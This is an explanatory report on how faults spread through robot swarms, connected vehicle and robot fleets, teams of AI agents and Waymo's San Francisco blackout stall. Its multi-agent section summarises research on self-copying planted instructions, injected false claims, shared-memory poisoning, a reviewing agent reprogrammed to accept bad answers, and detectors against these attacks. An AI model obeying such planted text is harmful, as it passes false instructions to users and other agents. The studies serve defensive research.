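Robots often have to agree on a number, such as a common speed, while exchanging messages only with their neighbours. The simplest method is repeated averaging, in which each robot replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values until the values converge. A single faulty robot can defeat this method by never changing its value, because the other robots gradually converge on its value.

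LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule in which each robot discards extreme values before averaging. The designer chooses F, the number of faulty neighbours that each robot should tolerate. The robot discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own, or all the values on a side if there are fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

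Suppose a robot holds 11 and receives 10, 12 and 50. Plain averaging gives 20.75. With F = 1, the robot discards 50 and 10, then averages 11 and 12 to get 11.5. The 10 was probably a good value, but the robot has no way to check.

As long as no robot has more than F faulty neighbours, the working robots' values stay within their starting range. A false value above that range is always among the F highest, so the rule removes it. But the robots may still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot exchanges values with everyone in its own group and with two robots in the other. If one group starts at 10, the other at 20, and F is 2, every robot discards both values from the other group, so the groups never agree. This happens even though no robot is faulty and five robots would have to be lost to split the network in two. An operator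 who divides a fleet into districts with only a few links between them could create the same deadlock.

The network therefore needs enough direct links between groups. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the rule leads to agreement if, for any two separate groups of robots in the network, at least one contains a robot with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Even if F of those neighbours are faulty and the rule discards the values of F others, at least one good outside value remains to pull the robot towards the rest. If every robot can exchange values with every other, the exact requirement is at least 3F + 1 robots, as in the generals problem.

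The researchers know of no efficient way to check whether an existing network meets the condition, because it covers every possible pair of groups. It is easier to design the network to meet the condition from the start. For F = 1, an operator could begin with five robots that all exchange values with one another, then add robots one at a time, each receiving values from at least three already in the network. The links may change as the robots move, as long as the network meets the condition again at regular intervals.

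LeBlanc and colleagues tested the filtering rule only in simulation, on a network of 14 members in which the faulty member had the most links. Under plain averaging, it drove the others outside their starting range. The filter prevented this, but the faulty member could still determine where within that range the others settled. That may be harmless if the robots start at similar speeds, but it matters if their starting speeds differ widely.

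Lamport and colleagues warn that informal reasoning about algorithms of this type is especially likely to go wrong. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) supports the warning, since its computer-checked proof of the filtering rule exposed imprecise wording in the main theorem and several missing steps in the original proof.

### Swarms that exclude faulty robots

Filtering leaves the faulty robots in the group, so they can keep sending false values. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a method that gradually silences them. Their 24 small wheeled robots drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to estimate what share was white, which was actually 25%. Up to nine robots always reported 0%.

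Each robot held a copy of a shared record, a blockchain. A robot had to spend tokens to submit an estimate. A program stored on the blockchain compared the estimates, rejected outliers and paid a reward for each one it accepted. All robots received a basic income of tokens so that they could take part at the start, but these payments became rarer over time. The robots that always reported 0% earned no rewards and soon ran out of tokens.

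With no faulty robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. With nine faulty robots, it stayed below 2.2 points, although the group took longer to settle on an answer. Averaging 15 correct readings with nine zeros would have given 15.6%, an error of 9.4 points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below 3 points.

Nine faulty robots out of 24 is more than the seven that the 3f + 1 bound allows, but the bound does not apply here because the robots sign their messages. The faulty robots only reported a wrong number, and Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated ones could get around their program. The method needs a majority of the robots to maintain the record, so it would fail if most of the swarm were compromised. The physical robots were tested in only five runs per setting. In one long simulation, two working robots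 happened to send poor estimates early on, and they earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the run.

Newer experiments have tested physical robots in harder conditions. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), the researchers programmed some robots as attackers, and some of these blocked other robots' cameras and switched on blue lights to disrupt their readings. Robots also had ordinary faults, such as getting stuck because of poor obstacle sensors. But the researchers stopped the experiment to repair any robot with a lasting fault, such as a broken motor, so the trials leave out the kind of failure that did the most damage in Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm.

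All the robots in the study by Strobel and colleagues belonged to the swarm from the start. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) examines swarms that robots can join later and whose members can remove one another. In one experiment, each newcomer had a 50% chance of being faulty, and the swarm nearly tripled in size before shrinking. In a separate test of whether faulty robots could take over the swarm, the pattern of removals was similar in physical robots and in simulations.

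The swarms also removed many working robots, especially when the faulty ones behaved cleverly. One reason was a rule meant to catch robots that collude. It flags any estimate too close to the swarm's average, but working robots' estimates also approach the average as the swarm converges on an answer.

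## How does malicious code spread through a fleet?

Malicious code can make a working machine faulty by altering the software that controls it. The faulty robots in those swarm experiments could send false numbers, but they could not do this. Malicious code may spread by contagion, with one infected machine infecting the next over a radio or network link. Engineers call code that spreads this way without human help a worm. An intruder may also break into a server that every machine obeys and send commands or software to all of them at once, which makes the intrusion a common cause of failure.

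### A worm among smart lamps

*IoT Goes Nuclear* (Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2017) estimates when a worm would spread widely among Philips Hue lamps, which receive commands and software updates by short-range radio. The lamps had a test that should have stopped strangers from taking them over at a distance, but a bug let the researchers get past it. Philips also protected the updates for all the lamps with one secret key, which the researchers extracted with equipment costing a few hundred dollars. They could then load altered software that the lamps accepted as genuine.

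Ronen and colleagues made lamps flicker from a moving car more than 70 metres away. They also flew a drone towards an office building from 350 metres away and made the lamps inside flash SOS in Morse code. They only calculated how an infection would spread through a city, using percolation theory, which studies when scattered points join into one large cluster. If lamps are scattered at random over the 105 square kilometres of Paris, the infection spreads everywhere when there are more than about 15,000 lamps and dies out when there are fewer. They thought Paris almost certainly had more than that already.

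A threshold of about this size follows from simple geometry. With 15,000 lamps, there is one for every 7,000 square metres. If a lamp's radio reaches 100 metres, it covers about 31,400 square metres, so the average lamp has about 4.5 others in range. That is roughly the number at which randomly scattered points join into one large network. In a random network, one link per machine is enough, but lamps need more because they link only to nearby lamps. If walls cut the range to 50 metres, the threshold would rise to about 60,000 lamps.

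Ronen and colleagues write that the worm could cover a city within minutes. The centre of a circular city of this size is almost 6 kilometres from its edge, so the worm would need at least 58 hops of 100 metres to get there. That would take about ten minutes at ten seconds per hop, or about an hour at one minute per hop. Either would leave little time to respond, and the damage could be permanent because the malicious software can block all later updates. Philips confirmed the takeover flaw and issued an update that fixed it.

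### Robots that could infect their neighbours

A robot can carry a worm further than a lamp can, because it moves. On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in four models from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells humanoid and four-legged robots in large numbers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw was in the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi, and it gave an attacker within range complete control. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the flaw, called it "wormable" because an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them automatically. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the Austin hacker group AHA!, an attacker could also walk a captured robot towards others to bring them into range.

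This spread was an inference. The code the finders described publishing only reboots a robot, and AHA! graded the flaw at the proof-of-concept stage, below active attacks. Other researchers have since passed an infection between real robots. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports a controlled test in which the security firm Darknavy hijacked a humanoid robot by talking to it. That robot then sent the malicious code by short-range radio to a second robot, which was not connected to the network, and the attackers controlled both within minutes.

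In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws in the G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid, that also allow one robot to attack the next. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme tried this on only two robots, in the same room. Such a test shows that the infection can pass from one robot to another, but it does not measure the branching ratio. In a warehouse with dozens of G1s, that ratio might be well above the threshold, but in a laboratory with only one, a worm could go no further. None of these reports describes an outbreak outside a test.

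Unitree responded slowly to the first flaw. The people who found it contacted the company in May 2025, and AHA! records that Unitree said in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked the recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not fix the flaw.

### One key for every machine

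The lamp worm and the 2025 Unitree flaw both relied on keys that were the same in every unit. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports this for the G1. A key is a secret number that a machine uses to tell genuine messages from false ones. If all robots of a model share a key, an attacker can buy one robot, take it apart in private for as long as necessary, and use the extracted key on all the others, whereas a key unique to one robot would give access only to that robot.

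Robots that run identical software share its programming mistakes. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, but attacking another G1 with the same software would take no new research. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, states that all Unitree models use software derived from the same codebase. A single mistake therefore exposed both the humanoids and the four-legged robots.

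In the contagion formula, q is the chance that a link transmits the infection. Shared keys and software raise q, and a mixture of makes lowers it. By Ronen and colleagues' estimate, 20,000 identical lamps in a city the size of Paris would be above the threshold. If the city instead had 10,000 lamps of each of two makes that could not infect each other, each make would be below it.

Giving each robot its own key helps only if the maker guards the keys. In the attack that Laflamme disclosed, an outsider needed the target robot's key, which only Unitree's server could decrypt. But the server decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), this closed the path to other people's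 robots, but owners could still obtain the keys to their own. A company that registers its whole fleet to one account may therefore still have a single weak point. The remaining flaws are in the robot's own software, and in late August The Hacker News could not confirm any release that fixed them.

### Cars on a shared phone network

Distance limits a worm only if it spreads over short-range links. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter drove it on a highway. Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015) reports that they could send commands to the steering, brakes and engine. The car was connected to Sprint's mobile network, which allowed any device on it to contact any other, anywhere in the United States, so the researchers did not need to enter a server belonging to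 the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler.

The two researchers report in a white paper published by the security company IOActive (2015) that they found 2,695 vehicles that seemed vulnerable in a single scanning session. Only 21 turned up twice, which suggested that the scan had missed many more. They estimated the total at between 292,000 and 471,000, but the eventual recall covered 1.4 million. They did not try to take over the vehicles they found and could not be certain that every one was vulnerable. The evidence that an attacker could control steering and brakes comes from tests with the Jeep.

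The white paper warns that a worm could have spread from vehicle to vehicle, and asks readers not to write one. On that network, every connected car was in effect a neighbour of every other. Starting from one car, if each infected car infected another every ten minutes, the number would pass 1.4 million within three and a half hours, ignoring the slowdown towards the end. A Bluetooth worm spreads much more slowly among stationary machines, because only those at the edge of the infected area still have uninfected neighbours.

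The phone network also offered a quick way to stop an attack. According to *Investigation* (2015), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the carrier closed the access on 22 July, two days after NHTSA received the researchers' report. Fiat Chrysler stated that this immediately ended the risk of long-range attacks. The cars still needed new software to remove the short-range Wi-Fi weakness, and owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how long these updates took.

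| Report date | Vehicles repaired or found to need no repair | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

When the regulator opened its investigation, it had no record of complaints, crashes or injuries. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reports that Fiat Chrysler knew of no unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles in real use.

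### Intruders in the maker's servers

An intruder who controls the maker's server can reach cars through it, without searching for vulnerable ones or infecting them one by one. In March 2017, the security researcher Jason Hughes gained access to Tesla's internal servers. Christian, in *A Hacker Reportedly Gained Access to Tesla’s Entire Fleet*, reports his claim that he could reach any Tesla in the network and even make it move. According to the original report, quoted in Slashdot's *How a White-Hat Hacker Once Gained Control of Tesla's Entire Fleet* (2020), he could use "Summon", which moves a parked car without a driver, but could not really send cars driving around everywhere.

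Hughes told Tesla immediately, and the company quickly fixed the vulnerability. Much of the story comes from Hughes himself, but Tesla paid him $50,000, several times its usual maximum reward, which suggests the access was serious. In July 2017, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a meeting of US governors that a fleet-wide hack was one of the company's biggest concerns, as Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* recounts.

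How many machines an intruder can reach depends on which server they enter. In 2022, 19-year-old David Colombo reported that he could control some functions of 25 Teslas around the world. Nicholas and Robertson (2022), in *Teen hacker says he’s found way to remotely control 25 Tesla EVs*, trace this to third-party software that only a small number of owners seemed to use. In 2019, a hacker reached many more cars through tracking apps. Ornes (2020), in *How to hack a self-driving car*, reports that the hacker could switch off the engines of tens of thousands of cars because their users had never changed the default password, 123456. One password therefore gave access to all of those cars, although each user could have changed it.

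An intruder can also use one machine to reach the server, and through it the rest of the fleet. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes this in tests of a robot lawnmower, the Hookii Neomow. Every mower contained the same login details for the maker's message server. Starting from one mower, the testers gained control of that server, found 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could command any of them. The mowers did not need to be near each other or directly linked.

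Unitree's robots have had weaknesses on both routes. Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 talk, describes a flaw in the company's cloud service that helped Darknavy's researchers gain complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the Internet. According to heise online's *39C3*, the researchers put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000, and coordinating thousands of hijacked robots is theoretically possible. The researchers also found a flaw in the radio link to the robot's handheld controller, which Unitree told them it could fix only in the next generation of hardware.

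### Different defences for the two routes

Operators can stop a worm without repairing every machine. If a city has 20,000 vulnerable lamps and the threshold for a city-wide outbreak is 15,000, updating a little over 5,000 of them at random is enough to prevent one. An attacker nearby can still infect the other lamps, but the infection cannot spread far. Operators can also remove the links between machines. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners in IEEE Spectrum to switch off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

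Partial repair gives no such protection against an intruder in the server. If the maker repairs a quarter of the machines so that they reject false commands, the intruder still controls the other three quarters. But the maker can protect the whole fleet by repairing the server, as Tesla did, as long as the intruder has not already changed the machines' software.

The maker can also limit the damage in advance by restricting what the server can order the machines to do. In the Tesla case, such limits meant that control of the server did not give control of the steering wheel on every road. A server that distributes software updates needs stricter protection, because a malicious update could remove these limits from the machines. Each machine can check that an update was signed with a key that the maker keeps off the server, and the maker can limit how many machines any one account can command.

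Attackers, like operators, may prefer to work through the server because it saves them from dealing with machines individually. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET told The Edge Singapore that he would worry more about stolen logins, management platforms and update systems than about attacks on single robots. The cases above support him on how far attacks can spread, since the lamp worm and the robot-to-robot attacks needed many machines close together, whereas Hughes needed only access to Tesla's servers.

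### Robot security since 2017

IOActive's 2026 review compares three consumer robots (the lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton) with more than a dozen robots that the company tested in 2017. The 2017 tests found nearly 50 flaws, including network services that required no login, unencrypted messages and unsigned updates. In 2026, IOActive found 38 flaws in the three consumer robots and rated 16 of them critical. None of the three had the basic protections that the company had recommended nine years earlier.

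Finding such flaws has changed much more. In the 2026 tests, an AI agent built by Alias Robotics received only the product's name and access to the robot. It looked for ways in, tested them and built working attacks, while human operators guided it and stepped in when a test reached a company's servers. IOActive reports that a consultant with such tools can now cover in hours what used to take weeks, and concludes that specialist knowledge is no longer a barrier. The tests do not quite establish that, because security professionals ran them. IOActive also sells robot-security assessments, and three consumer products cannot represent the whole industry. But if flaws become much easier to find and a fleet still shares its keys and software, attacking the whole fleet becomes easier too.

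Makers differ in how they respond to reports of vulnerabilities. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, told the testers that it was not pursuing such reports from outside researchers. Laflamme described Unitree's handling of his 2026 findings as close to ideal. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, and that two other Chinese robot makers, Deep Robotics and EngineAI, had none when Qiao wrote.

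## How do errors and hostile instructions spread between AI agents?

The worms that could infect lamps and robots worked by altering the machines' software. An AI agent can go wrong just from reading a message, with no change to its software. Its language model receives the task, the operator's rules, any documents the agent has opened and any messages from other agents as one stretch of text. Developers can label these parts, but the model still has to infer from the wording which sentences are information and which are instructions to follow.

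Suppose one agent at a delivery company reads suppliers' emails and another books vans. The first writes, "The north depot is closed, so send today's parcels to the south depot." This message contains a report and an order, and the booking agent is supposed to act on it. If the first agent misread an email and the depot is open, the parcels go to the wrong place even though the booking agent worked as designed. If an outsider planted the message in an email and the first agent repeated it, the booking agent receives the same words. The company can't simply cut the link between the agents, because the booking agent also gets its legitimate instructions through it.

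Conventional programs mostly exchange messages in fixed formats, so a receiver can reject one with a missing field. Agents often write to each other in ordinary prose. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fault can change the meaning of such a message but leave it readable.

### Ordinary errors

An agent can make a mistake without any attacker, and the next agent may repeat it or correct it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 500 chains built from three models (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B). Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored how unsupported the claims were, from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

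Errors don't always grow as they pass from agent to agent, since the later agents reduced unsupported claims. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The score depends partly on the judgment of another language model, which may miss some of the same errors as the agents.

Zhou and colleagues studied errors that arise between agents. They gave teams of agents, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, 100 tasks such as online shopping and software repair. The researchers blocked or delayed some of the agents' messages and left others with altered, outdated or missing content. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80% ended in a failed task.

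A missing message usually stops the work visibly, but an incomplete one may not. Among failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76% when part of a message was missing, and zero when the final message carrying the evidence never arrived. Some of these failures are milder than they sound, because Zhou and colleagues can count a run as failed if the supporting evidence did not reach the end. In one of their examples, the answer was correct.

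The harm also depends on the task. In one team layout, altered content caused 99.6% of online shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing content caused 53% of the shopping runs and all the repairs to fail.

Faults in the flow of messages are easier to handle than faults in their content. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing systems, each running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. One system, MetaGPT, imitates a software company, with agents that plan and write code in sequence. When the researchers flooded it with duplicate messages, sent messages in circles or delivered them to the wrong agents, it still completed over 93% of the tasks it could normally solve. Ordinary program code filtered out the surplus messages, so no language model had to recognise them. When they instead inserted false facts into the agents'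 reasoning, MetaGPT completed 45% of those tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3.

### Planted instructions that spread

A hostile message can contain an instruction to copy itself. An agent that obeys includes the message in its output, which passes it to the next agent. The message is then a worm written in ordinary language, as *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) described. *NetSafe*, from the same year, compared networks of different shapes and reported that attacks spread more easily in highly connected ones. Both papers used models that developers have since replaced.

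A false claim can spread widely even without an instruction to copy it, because agents reuse each other's work. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in six software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted another agent as affected if it repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected it. The notice eventually affected every agent in five of the six frameworks, even in some teams with a reviewer.

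Agents are built to obey those standing instructions, so this was a severe test. The researchers also inserted false claims as ordinary messages. Bare claims rarely made it into the finished work, succeeding less than 12% of the time in most combinations of framework and task. When the same kind of claim came with an official-sounding justification, such as company policy, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in the sixth.

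Xie and colleagues fitted a contagion model to their results. In each round, an agent holding a false claim passes it along each outgoing link with probability q and drops it with probability δ. The number of agents holding the claim tends to grow if q times the network's spectral radius exceeds δ. If every agent writes to every other agent, the spectral radius is the number of agents minus one.

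The fitted values for such teams were q = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With five agents, q times the spectral radius is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 59 times δ. If one agent starts with the claim, the model predicts that about 2.5 agents will hold it after one round, 3.9 after two and 4.6 after three.

Better correction alone would not bring this team below the threshold. Even if every agent dropped the claim after each round (δ = 1), 1.48 would still exceed δ, and the agents would keep passing the claim to one another. They would also have to accept it less often, with q below 0.25. The rule fails for a strictly one-way chain. The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the rule predicts no growth, but at q = 0.92, the fitted value for layered teams, an error would still survive four handovers about 72% of the time.

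The researchers therefore built a filter that splits each message into single claims, checks them against confirmed ones and returns contradictions to the sender. It kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### Corrupted shared memory

Many teams of agents keep shared notes that every member can read and add to. An agent can pick up a false entry from these notes long after the agent that wrote it has finished, so an investigator who reads only the latest messages may not find the source.

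*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tracked attacks through messages, shared memory, tools and the agents' actions. The study ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four frameworks, mainly using GPT-5.4. Attacks through conversation spread gradually. Attacks through tools and memory stayed partly local at first, then spread abruptly when other agents reused the stored material. Attacks that coordinated several agents spread fastest.

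The CASPIAN detector estimates how much each agent's activity helps predict what the others do next. It raises an alarm when this influence grows and the separate paths of influence begin to merge. In tests on the AutoGen framework, it caught 87% of attacks at a setting that also flagged 5% of harmless runs. A language model that judged each turn separately caught 41%, and one that read the whole record afterwards caught 71%.

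The 5% false-alarm rate could still be a serious burden. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, an operator would have to examine about 50 harmless runs for every attack. The tests included only 169 harmless scenarios, so the rate in everyday work might differ.

Shared memory can also help a team recover from errors. When Jia and colleagues removed essential information from an agent's output, MetaGPT still completed more than 90% of the tasks it could normally solve, because later agents could look up the missing details in a shared pool of messages. Camel, in which two agents take turns, completed about 67%. The two systems were doing different jobs, so memory may not explain the whole gap. A shared pool would also spread false information to every agent that relies on it.

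### Why studies disagree about the best layout

Studies disagree about which layout best withstands faults. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) favours a hierarchy, but Zhou and colleagues found hierarchies as fragile as chains. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that teams with more agents and links better withstand random agent failures, whereas Xie and colleagues saw a false claim spread through densely linked teams within three steps.

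| Study | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* | Agents' answers contained mistakes | A hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, the other two structures 10.5% and 23.7% |
| Jia and colleagues | A plan contained impossible steps | A system with a critic kept over 89% of its successes, a linear one 44% to 56% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages were lost, late or altered | A chain with a second route succeeded in 53.0% of runs, a plain chain in 3.3%, a hierarchy in 3.2% |
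| Xie and colleagues | One agent held a false claim | In a star, the claim reached all agents from the hub, but only 9.7% or 15.9% from an outer agent |

Part of the disagreement arises because studies use the same terms for different layouts. In the 2025 study, a hierarchy is one agent directing two others that also talk to each other. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, it is a supervisor and a worker, with only one route for the worker's evidence. A framework's name doesn't reliably indicate its layout either. Xie and colleagues class AutoGen as a network in which every agent talks to every other, Venkatesh and colleagues treat it as a hub-and-spoke network, and Zhou and colleagues used it to build all their layouts.

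Where the fault occurs matters even more. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the best layout was a chain with one extra link, which sends the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision. When the message carrying that evidence was lost, the extra link raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points compared with a plain chain. When an earlier message was lost, it made less than one point of difference, because the worker had nothing correct to send by either route.

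Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the handover that the extra link bypasses. If messages had been lost equally often at all three stages, the advantage would have been about 22 points.

The effect of extra links also depends on whether information is missing or false. More links help an agent that lacks a fact, because it can get the fact from any linked agent that has it, but they also give a false claim more chances to arrive. Similarly, in the threshold models described earlier, extra links raise β if a machine copies any neighbour, but can protect a machine that waits for several neighbours to agree. This may be why *ResMAS*, which tests random failures, favours dense networks. For Byzantine faults, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language-model agents were more reliable than teams of conventional ones across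 various layouts.

A second route helps only if the fault does not affect it too. Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejects faulty evidence and fetches it again. In a plain chain, the check raised successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18. When the same fault also corrupted the newly fetched evidence, no runs succeeded. The chain with a second route survived that fault, but failed in all 18 runs once the fault affected every route.

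Jia and colleagues can't separate the effect of a system's layout from the effect of its task, because MetaGPT wrote code, Camel shopped on a simulated website, and the system with a critic answered questions about tables. Their results are better evidence that a critic can catch a bad plan than that any particular layout is best.

### Stronger models do not remove the problem

Zhou and colleagues compared changing the model with changing the layout, using the same tasks and faults. Changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, since even a more capable model cannot use evidence that never reaches it. Adding a second route rescued between 19% and 27%.

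A model that follows instructions more faithfully can let more errors through. In the table-reading system, one agent judges the answers and sends bad ones back for correction. Jia and colleagues changed this judge's standing instructions to make it accept every answer, then put errors into the answers. With GPT-5, the system completed only 6% of the tasks it could normally solve, because the judge usually obeyed and let the errors through. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it completed 71%, because the judge often ignored the changed instruction and challenged the answers.

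That does not make the weaker model safer in general. GPT-5 did better when the agents' reasoning contained false facts that could be corrected by comparing them with the original task, but worse when the false text was an instruction it was supposed to obey. A designer who relies on a reviewing agent therefore needs to protect the reviewer's instructions as well as choose a capable model.

### Agents from one company and from several

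The remedies tested in these experiments assume that one operator controls the whole team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when no single operator does. The Gradient Institute produced it for an Australian government department, as a follow-up to the institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). The 2026 report sorts deployments by how much common authority the agents' owners share.

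Within one organisation, a single operator has authority over every agent. An insurer that runs its own claims-processing agents could trace a false entry through its records, correct the shared memory and add a second route for evidence, all without asking anyone else.

When several organisations place agents in a shared marketplace, they may agree on rules, but none of them controls the whole system. Suppose a supplier's agent sends a false delivery date to a retailer's agent. The retailer can check the date, but it cannot correct the memory of the supplier's agent or see which message introduced the error. The retailer's interests may also differ from the supplier's, and Reid and colleagues identify such misaligned incentives as a source of new failures in systems shared by several organisations.

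On the open Internet, an agent may deal with strangers' agents under no common authority. Reid and colleagues argue that controls then depend increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action. An organisation can still restrict what its own agent accepts and does, but it can't stop a false claim from spreading among agents it doesn't control.

### How closely test teams resemble deployed ones

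The experiments resemble real deployments in some ways. Most use published frameworks, and Zhou and colleagues' tasks include repairing real software projects and multi-step office work. But the teams are small. The longest layout in the Zhou study has four agents, and the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues highlight have three. A hub that serves hundreds of agents, or a shared memory that persists for months, may behave differently.

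The researchers also choose the fault and where it occurs. This lets them compare layouts fairly, but it doesn't show how often such faults happen in practice. If one job in 1,000 suffered a communication fault and 80% of those jobs failed, the faults would spoil only 8 jobs in 10,000. The losses would be far more serious if a fault affected every tenth job, or if an attacker could cause one at will. To estimate its losses, a company would need to know how often messages go wrong in its own system, but some of the most damaging faults leave no immediate sign in the records.

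## Why do whole fleets stop at once?

When Waymo cars stalled across San Francisco in December 2025, they were running the same software, relying on the same remote staff and facing the same problem on the same afternoon. The cars had passed nothing to each other, so an investigator could not trace the failure from car to car the way one can trace a false claim through a team of AI agents.

### The San Francisco blackout

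On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) put the number of homes and businesses affected at 130,000. Traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction until somebody answers.

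Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the state regulator. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind, which left some cars stopped at junctions without working signals, waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots. Service resumed the next day.

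*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that an ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew. The dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city first messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

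Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, probably mostly on hold. So the blackout overloaded two support desks, the one that handles requests from cars and the one that takes calls from emergency crews. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when five calls lasting 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

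Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which may be one reason for the delay. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants treat each car as a separate case.

One incident does not fit Waymo's timeline. When the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, a Waymo car was blocking traffic and firefighters had to move it. That was more than two and a half hours before the reported surge in requests. The car may have stopped for another reason, or the trouble may have begun earlier than Waymo's filing suggests.

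Accounts also differ on why Waymo suspended the service, though both could be true. Waymo's post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, links the suspension to the city's request that residents stay off the streets. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising a later investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive to demand the suspension.

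Waymo explained in the post that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. Waymo has since changed the software so that it can mark a region as blacked out, which makes cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. An internal alert also now warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. The whole fleet received the blackout feature, so a mistake in marking a region would affect every car there.

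### What the published figures count

Several figures about the blackout seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed that Saturday |
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm |
| 1,593 | Stops there of two minutes or more, recorded as needing outside help |
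| 63 or 64 | Stops that ended with somebody retrieving the car by hand |
| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city between 2 pm and midnight |

Waymo first claimed that its stoppage data were confidential, then reported 1,593 stops in January. GSMinfo's summary of the Fast Company investigation gives almost 1,600 stops and about 60 cars moved by hand, but it doesn't independently confirm Waymo's figure, because ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* attributes the number of stops to Waymo's own data. SFCTA, the county transport authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This must be a mistake, because only 829 were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

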